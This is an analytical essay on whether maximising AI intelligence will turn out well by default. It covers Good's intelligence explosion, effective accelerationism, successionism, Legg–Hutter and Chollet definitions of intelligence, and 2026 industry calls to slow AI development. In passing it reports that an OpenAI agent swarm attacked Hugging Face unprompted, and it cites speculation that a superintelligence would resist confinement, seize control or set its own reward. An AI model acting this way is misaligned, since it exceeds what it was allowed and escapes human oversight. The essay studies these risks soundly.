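# Will maximising intelligence turn out fine? The techno-futurist claim and the objections to it

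## The claim and the people who make it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began as an attempt to make machines do things that people do by thinking. Almost from the start, some researchers wondered what would happen if machines became much better at thinking than people. Many who have since taken up the question see a serious danger in that prospect. A smaller group believes, without attaching conditions, that increasing intelligence as far as possible will by default lead to a good outcome.

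The words "by default" matter most in this claim. Many people think that very intelligent machines could cure diseases and end poverty. Those who hold the claim also think that the good result comes with the intelligence, so nobody has to decide what the machines should be for, or hold them back until someone has shown that they are safe.

### Good's last invention

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, ended a 1951 lecture by saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile history of the subject, starts with that lecture. Turing did not say whether the change would be welcome. The British mathematician I. J. Good promised that it would be in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

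Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The usual term now is superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, requires only that the system can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks at which humans are already near the ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks where "better" has no reasonably clear meaning, though poetry is a borderline case.

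Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". AI companies call the process behind it recursive self-improvement.

I. J. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later redesign adds r times as much as the one before it. If r is a half, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. An explosion therefore requires that each machine can improve on the last and that the improvements don't shrink too quickly as the easy ones run out. Whether they shrink too quickly is a question of fact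 about AI research, which a definition cannot settle.

Good famously concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out the condition. Organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* puts a full stop after "make", and a Gizmodo article puts an ellipsis there.

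The missing words make Good's promise depend on controlling the machine, a problem he had not solved and hoped the machine would solve for him. This is a little circular, since people would need some reason to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about controlling it. Good also admitted that he could not guess the principles on which later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

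Good nonetheless opened the same paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which James Barrat printed in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

### The claim as an argument

With the proviso gone, Good's sentence is already close to the claim. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

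1. There is no known limit to how far intelligence can increase.
2. More intelligence brings more good.
3. So people should increase intelligence as far and as fast as they can, and they need make no separate effort to choose the outcome.

The first premise only has to claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, not that it is unlimited.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. To support the conclusion, that premise has to hold at every level of intelligence up to superintelligence, whoever has the intelligence and whatever they use it for. It is not enough that cleverness has mostly helped so far, because the next increase could be the exception.

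Even if more intelligence brings more good, it does not follow that no steering is needed. A farmer may do well to dig ditches even if more rain means a better harvest. The conclusion also requires that steering would do too little good to justify its downsides, or that it would do harm. Some who hold the claim do argue this, saying that caution delays cures or that whoever does the steering will use it to gather power. Those are substantive points, but they are separate from the point about intelligence and need their own evidence.

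The conclusion also combines a forecast that superintelligence will turn out well with advice to speed it up. Someone could accept the forecast and not care whether superintelligence arrives in five years or in fifty. The people who want to speed it up usually think that each year of delay does harm, for example through deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

### Four reasons for the second premise

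Why should more intelligence bring more good? The people who hold the claim give four different answers, often several in one breath.

The most familiar argument is the problem-solving argument, which holds that intelligence solves problems, so more of it leaves fewer problems and better lives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relies on it in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and it underlies much of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasting.

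According to the better-values argument, a more intelligent mind will see more clearly what is good and will act on it. This view comes most naturally to moral realists, who think that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. But a moral realist can consistently deny that knowing what is good is enough to make a mind pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, relied on the better-values argument when he was young.

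People who make the selection argument focus on the process rather than the mind it produces. They say that evolution, markets or physics favour intelligence, so we can trust the process and should speed it up. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the effective accelerationism movement, argues this way. The movement's notes on its principles refer to the philosopher Nick Land.

The successor argument holds that intelligence itself is what matters, so it would be good for more intelligent machines to take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec expressed a similar view in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the writer Daniel Faggella defend versions of it today.

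These people do not all mean the same thing by a good outcome. Andreessen means people living longer and richer lives, whereas proponents of the successor argument recommend a future that may have no people at all. Two people can agree that maximising intelligence will turn out fine even if one would consider the other's good outcome a catastrophe, so an argument for one of these futures does not necessarily support another.

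### From Moravec to the successionists

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) presented intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the world much as children do. Kurzweil reached a far larger public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast that humans themselves would go beyond biology. *Current Affairs* credits him with popularising the utopian picture of superintelligence from the 1990s on. The "singularity" is the point after which machine intelligence changes life so much that earlier experience is no guide.

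Yudkowsky's case is the most instructive because he held the claim in almost pure form and then gave it up. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He later described his reasoning in a series of blog posts from 2008 that includes "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". He thought that if some things are truly worth doing, a mind far more intelligent than his would find out what they are and do them, and if nothing is, nothing would be lost whatever the machine did. Either way, he concluded, it should be built quickly. In 2000 he co-founded an institute for that purpose, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

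Yudkowsky came to reject both halves of the argument over the next few years. He had pictured a machine that would review its goals and discard the foolish ones, as a thoughtful person might. He now thought that a machine would do this only if its design made it do so, and that most designs would not. The second half fails because people care a good deal about whether they live or die, even if no moral truth binds every possible mind, so there is still plenty to lose. The institute turned to the risks of AI in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but he had no motive to find fault with it when he started, and the fault he found is in the premise it most depends on.

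The claim came back as a movement in May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters want technology, and above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. *Forbes* later revealed that Jezos was Verdon. Prominent people in technology took an interest, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some supporters put "e/acc" after their names online.

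The claim's supporters may accept less of it than their slogans suggest. One anonymous poster quoted in The New Atlantis stated the claim exactly, urging readers to build something, anything hard, and adding, "Existence will take care of the rest." But Verdon and his co-founder, who goes by the name Bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support alignment, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people want. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". If they mean that alignment must succeed for the result to be good, they are no longer claiming that it will be good by default. They may instead mean that engineers will do this work anyway in the course of making products that sell, in which case they can keep the claim, but it then depends on markets as well as on intelligence.

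Verdon also goes further in his notes than Andreessen's argument requires. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reprints, with approval, excerpts in which he says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. By 2025 and 2026, people who welcomed, or at least accepted, replacement by AI were called successionists.

### Optimists who want someone to steer

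Conditional optimists are easy to mistake for people who make the claim. They expect great benefits from AI, sometimes as great as anything Kurzweil has forecast, but they think the benefits depend on what people choose to do.

The mathematician John von Neumann held a similar view in 1955. In an essay that Nielsen quotes at length, he called technological power "an ambivalent achievement", because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He hoped for safety from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", for which he thought people would need intelligence as well as patience and flexibility. Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do enormous damage if it obeyed a murderous cult. The docility that Good's proviso requires therefore protects whoever gives the orders, but it may not protect anyone else.

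In 2026 conditional optimism became the stated position of the people who run the leading AI companies. In January Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it is deeply unclear whether society's institutions are mature enough to handle the power AI will give them. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research.

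Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, so Good's process was beginning in earnest. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, increasing capability while holding everything else fixed would make the outcome worse, which directly contradicts the second premise.

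Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI development, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two days later, Altman said AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it or if power became concentrated in one person or company,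 according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

Both men returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

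Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, departed further from the claim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This proposal rejects maximising as such, even though OpenAI's business is making AI more intelligent. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that the position did not come naturally to him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

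Critics see self-interest in the executives' warnings. In September the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, similarly complained about the November plan, saying that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules but small ones cannot. As of 2 December no new laws had followed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason not to treat the warnings as proof of danger. But it doesn't support the claim that maximising intelligence will turn out fine, because AI could still need steering even if rules that favour big companies are a bad way to do it.

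The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a harder objection to Amodei from the other side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz agrees that careless builders can make the risks much worse, but he doubts that careful ones can make them small, at least with the care Anthropic now takes. So conditional optimism also relies on an unproved premise, that good steering would be enough.

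## What "intelligence" means in this claim

The premise that more intelligence brings more good is hard to judge without knowing what "intelligence" means. I. J. Good's definition requires only that a machine outperform people at intellectual activities, without specifying the activities or their purpose. Kurzweil's is more specific. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote him as defining intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". On that definition, a more intelligent being is better at achieving its goals, which is good only if the goals are good.

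Researchers have proposed other definitions, some of them precise enough that one can work out what maximising them would amount to.

### The general factor

Psychologists started with tests. In 1905 Alfred Binet gave French children thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and remembering digits, and found that the results predicted how well they did at school. At about the same time, Charles Spearman studied the tendency of people who do well at one kind of mental task to do well at others. Someone who is good with words is, on average, also better than most people with numbers and shapes. Spearman called what these abilities share the general factor, or g, and psychologists estimate it by combining a person's scores on many tasks. Some psychologists take g to be intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter recount that others put it at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised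 abilities such as musical sense below it.

Nobody can maximise IQ for everyone, because an IQ is a position within a population. Testers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually count 15 points as one standard deviation. If everybody became twice as good at the tests, the average would return to 100 once testers updated their norms. A machine IQ of several thousand therefore has no clear meaning.

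Trying instead to maximise the raw scores from which psychologists estimate g might not produce a machine with wide ability. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer running only special-purpose programs for number sequences, analogies and patterns of shapes could earn a respectable score and be next to useless at everything else. A high score is good evidence of wide ability in a person because abilities are correlated in people, but they need not be in a machine built to pass the test.

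Intelligence tests, which have long been used to rank people socially, do predict academic performance and success in other demanding mental work. This is presumably part of why the claim sounds plausible. But the tests predict how well the person tested will do, and are of little use in predicting whether anyone else will benefit.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would work for any machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and concluded that most shared the same core idea, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so it could apply to a person, a program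 or perhaps even a market.

To turn this into mathematics, Legg and Hutter have the agent and the environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The total reward over the whole interaction can never exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, and K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

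Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody thinks 58 is the more intelligent answer. They want their measure to reward agents that expect simple patterns, as people do.

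The resulting rankings are mostly sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) add in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult even to build a practical test. Maximising universal intelligence would mean getting as close to AIXI as real machines allow.

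Even a very high score doesn't guarantee success on any one occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes keeps the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will have learned to say yes every time, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent person who never noticed the pattern might survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. Intelligence improves the odds of success, but that may not be very reassuring if a superintelligence makes one mistake that nobody can undo.

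### A ranking that can reverse

A small example shows a problem with the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest descriptions take 3 bits and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, so it scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0, and scores about 0.094. On this measure, A is more intelligent because it does well in the environment with the larger weight.

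But the length of a description depends on the language it is in. A programming language with a command for the second environment might need only 3 bits to describe it and 5 to describe the first. This swaps the weights, so B now scores well above A, although neither agent has changed.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with K = 3 and K = 5 | Score with K = 5 and K = 3 |
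|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change this way. They noted that switching languages can lengthen descriptions by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. They expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the languages were simple. A fixed amount matters little when descriptions are very long, but here the shortest ones get most of the weight, and ten extra bits shrink a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

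Hutter himself later helped to show how bad the problem can get. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take the agent that scores highest in one language and choose a new language based on its first move. The new language puts nearly all the weight on a world where that move leads to no reward forever and any other move leads to full reward forever. The agent now scores close to 0, and every agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1. By choosing the language in a similar way, they can bring any agent that a computer could run as close to the top score as they like, including one that does nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

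These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the ones behind the do-nothing result unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. We could require a language to be easy to translate into some standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The justification for the weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

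Which agent is "as intelligent as possible" therefore depends on how the environments are weighted, so whoever picks the weights already has some influence over the answer.

### Where the reward comes from

The source of the reward matters even more to the claim than the choice of language. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much as it can. They chose this so that people could set the same agent any task, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog different tricks. One environment might reward designing a vaccine, and another might reward designing a germ that defeats it. The formula gives both equal weight if their descriptions are equally long, because it takes no account of whether a reward is worth earning.

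Leike and Hutter observe that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that avoids reward into one that seeks it. There is therefore an agent that understands the world as well as AIXI does but uses that understanding to minimise reward instead of maximising it.

This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). But Legg and Hutter separated intelligence from goals by definition, without showing that the two are independent in real minds. Their formula therefore can't refute the view that intelligent beings tend to end up with good goals. It only means that this view needs a further argument.

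Legg and Hutter admit that their framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own reward, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They also say that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world. Someone would have to design that system, or let it arise by accident, and the definition of intelligence does not specify what it should reward.

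A believer in the better-values argument may reply that they would not call an expert collector of arbitrary rewards intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence gives them some support, since it includes "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" (quoted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, an unsigned draft chapter from Stellenbosch University). If wisdom involves wanting the right things, a superintelligence will be good more or less by definition. But the believer then has to show that building more capable machines produces such wisdom. Test scores and solved problems are evidence of capability, and anyone who infers wisdom from them has changed the meaning of "intelligence" partway through the argument.

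### Learning new skills quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that performance is a poor guide to intelligence, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still fail at a new one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. This measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old.

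Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and neither has seen a certain game. If one plays well after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent on this definition, even if they end up equally good. Chollet also says that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans and give it similar starting knowledge. Researchers then don't have to weigh up every possible environment, because they openly choose the human ones.

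Maximising intelligence in Chollet's sense would mean building a system that needs as little experience as possible to master anything a person could learn. That would be useful where data are scarce, as with rare diseases. But the benefits that supporters of the claim promise come from skill, and a system might be brilliant at designing drugs only because it had learned from everything ever written about chemistry. It would score lower on Chollet's measure for needing so much experience. A system that learned quickly would score highly whether it learned medicine or fraud.

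*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. That seems right. Legg and Hutter also chose to leave efficient use of computing power out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But their measure favours agents that learn quickly from data, so they are closer to Chollet on that point than they first appear.

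### Keeping options open

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a definition with no external reward at all. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), they suggest that intelligent behaviour comes from keeping as many futures open as possible. They take all the paths that a system could follow over a set period and calculate the entropy of those paths, which is high when many different futures are about equally likely. Leaving out a physical constant, a system with only one possible future has a path entropy of 0, and one with eight equally likely futures has ln 8, or about 2.1. They then apply a force

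F = T × ∇S

where S is the path entropy, ∇S points in the direction in which it rises fastest, and T sets how strong the force is.

Wissner-Gross and Freer tried the force in four computer simulations. A particle in a box moved to the middle, where it had the most room to move. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it there, because the pole could then easily fall in any direction. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing a third that was stuck inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. The last two simulations imitate tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Wissner-Gross and Freer did not program the discs to do any of this, though they did build the puzzles and impose the force.

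The physicist Bert Kappen doubts that the force can do what they say. In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) works through the case where time moves in small steps and random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step adds the same amount wherever the system starts. S is therefore the same everywhere, so the force is zero. Kappen argues that this covers the particle and the pole, and that walls make no difference if objects bounce off them without loss. His objection might not apply to the two animal puzzles if some of what happens in them is hidden from the calculation, but Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention this. If Kappen is right, the simulations need another explanation, although intelligent beings may still like to keep their options open.

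A machine that maximised open futures would give no weight to what happened in them. A future in which a city thrives and one in which it burns both add to the variety, so the machine would keep both possible rather than prevent the fire. Yet much of what people want from a good outcome is for certain things to become impossible, or nearly so.

A defender could answer that disasters usually close off more futures than they open. That is plausible when the disaster would destroy the machine, but less so when only its rivals would suffer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent trying to maximise almost anything will increase its own options and reduce those of its competitors, as a good player does in the board game Othello. On that view, options are an instrumental goal, a means to some further goal, and the definition still doesn't specify what that further goal should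 be.

Wissner-Gross has not claimed that the result would be benign. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he was asked how friendly such a superintelligence would be and replied, "we don't yet have a universal answer to that." He pointed out that his discs had cooperated when cooperation opened up more futures. He also suggested that such an AI would by its nature resist confinement, and that superintelligence might emerge from the effort to take control of the world. These were speculations from four toy simulations, but they offer the claim little support.

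### One scale or many abilities

All these definitions put intelligence on a scale, and some critics deny that such a scale exists. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues this by comparing caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees. Each animal has capacities that the others lack and that suit the life it leads. Extra capacities might even harm an animal by using up energy or giving it more information than it can usefully sort through. The draft concludes that calling something superintelligent means little without saying in what respect it is superior and what it is supposed to do.

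The draft adds that even a thermostat counts as intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition. This is a little unfair, because they measure a degree of ability across a wide range of environments, and a thermostat would score near the bottom. The broader objection still holds. The example of agents A and B supports it, because each is better than the other at something, and ranking one above the other requires a choice of weights.

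The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in a 2017 essay for *Wired*, adding that improving one ability means giving up some of another. He compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, grants that no mind can be best at everything. But it argues that Kelly mistakes the limits of brains for limits on intelligence. Human brains have to run on little energy, shed heat and fit through a birth canal, and their cells could not be much smaller without firing at random, but none of these limits applies to a machine. The post also notes that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, whereas they would tend to be worse at others if abilities traded off against one another.

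Kelly and Hoel could appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats any other on average across all possible problems, counted equally. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. They are correct, but the ranking then depends on weights that Leike and Hutter found to be subjective.

Abilities are correlated in people, who all have the same basic kind of brain. They need not be correlated in machines. Deep Blue, for example, was good at chess and nothing else. Combining an AI model's results on many tests into one score wouldn't show that the abilities tested are correlated, because any set of results has an average. Even if models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, that might be because their builders had designed and trained them in similar ways, and the same abilities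 might not be correlated in a different kind of machine.

The claim doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If we add an agent C to the earlier example that earns 0.95 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second, C beats A in both and at least equals B in both, so it has the highest score whatever the weights. Similarly, a machine could be better than people at science, persuasion, planning and everything else on some list, even if nobody knew how to combine these abilities into a single score. Such a machine would be superintelligent in the usual sense.

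Leike and Hutter prove that, across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any agent, one can invent an environment that rewards its particular behaviour and penalises any other. "Better at everything" can therefore only mean better at everything on a limited list that somebody has drawn up, presumably of things people care about.

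The Stellenbosch draft also doubted that AI would soon get far along any such list. It saw no good reason to assume that fluent language would lead to social skills or scientific creativity, and it sided with sceptics of the idea that AI would go on to build ever better AI. That last doubt now looks weaker than the others. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to help build its successors and that this had sped up progress. He runs an AI company, so his word is not independent evidence, and an early speed-up could still fade. Even if it lasts, skill at building AI is one ability among many, and anyone who expects social skills or wisdom to come with it still has to explain why.

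## The argument that more intelligence solves more problems

The problem-solving argument starts from the common observation that intelligent people can solve problems that others can't. In its best-known recent statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that intelligence "makes everything better" and that clever people, and societies with many of them, do better than others by nearly every available measure. He lists old problems and the inventions made to solve them, such as electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution for starvation. He expects AI to solve more, because he sees it as a "universal problem solver".

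Andreessen also makes an economic version of this argument. He measures abundance by falling prices, and thinks that if intelligence and energy became almost free, every physical good would become as cheap as a pencil. He concludes that people should let intelligence and energy feed each other and "drive them both to infinity".

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in an interview reported by McDowell (2026) that when he pitched the company to investors in 2010, step one was "Solve intelligence" and step two was "Use it to solve everything else." He said people were confused, but "we really meant it". The formula alone doesn't commit Hassabis to the claim that maximising intelligence will turn out fine, since someone who expects a good outcome only under certain conditions could adopt it too.

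Andreessen gives no figures for his comparison of societies, and even if it were right, it wouldn't be enough to prove his claim. Rich countries can afford better schools and food, which raise test scores, so success probably causes some of the difference in intelligence. Intelligence also helps people partly by putting them ahead of others. If a clever applicant gets a job that somebody else would have had, making every applicant cleverer wouldn't let more of them have it.

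To get from past inventions to the conclusion that more intelligence will leave people better off, the argument needs three premises:

1. Our main problems remain unsolved because we lack the intelligence to solve them.
2. Once somebody finds a solution, people use it.
3. The new powers that intelligence brings help more than they harm.

### What intelligence has to wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to do enormous good, but he rejects the idea that it would solve every scientific problem almost at once, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

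Amodei borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He suggests five things that might limit a very intelligent machine.

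One limit is the speed of physical processes. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. An AI that designed it instantly would get it to patients in eight years instead of ten, and a more intelligent AI would save no more time unless it could also shorten the tests.

A lack of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same data, though they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

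Some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in measuring them grow very fast. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, then measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity. He thinks even an incredibly powerful AI could predict their motion only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

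People also limit how quickly intelligence can solve problems. Laws require clinical trials, patients keep their habits and governments move slowly. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies work. He assumes that an aligned AI would respect such constraints even when they are inefficient. An AI that ignored them might get results faster, but some of these constraints also protect people.

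The last constraint is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a certain minimum of energy.

Amodei thinks these constraints will limit intelligent machines at first, but that the machines will gradually find ways around most of them, though not around physical laws. They could, for example, invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help redesign clinical trials.

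He is most hopeful about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

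These are one former biologist's impressions, and the CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. Researchers worked out what CRISPR does partly by noticing that pieces of it matched the DNA of viruses, which they couldn't do until someone had sequenced those viruses, so some of the 25 years were spent waiting for data. Amodei's case still makes it likely that more intelligence would speed up science, perhaps by a lot. But "to infinity" is poor advice on his account, because adding intelligence does little once a task has enough of it.

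### Mathematics, where less stands in the way

For years the standard example of AI solving a scientific problem was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. According to the notes to a conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, it solved a fifty-year grand challenge. AlphaFold supports Hassabis's formula, but it also supports Amodei's point about data, because it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

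Extra intelligence should help mathematics with the least delay, because mathematicians need no cells, accelerators or patients. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which formed 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results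 came from one AI agent responding to one prompt.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It also revised fourteen others. At that point, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others may contain errors. The independent mathematicians it had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

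Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the result is new or important. OpenAI had announced ten earlier results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Experts who went through the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

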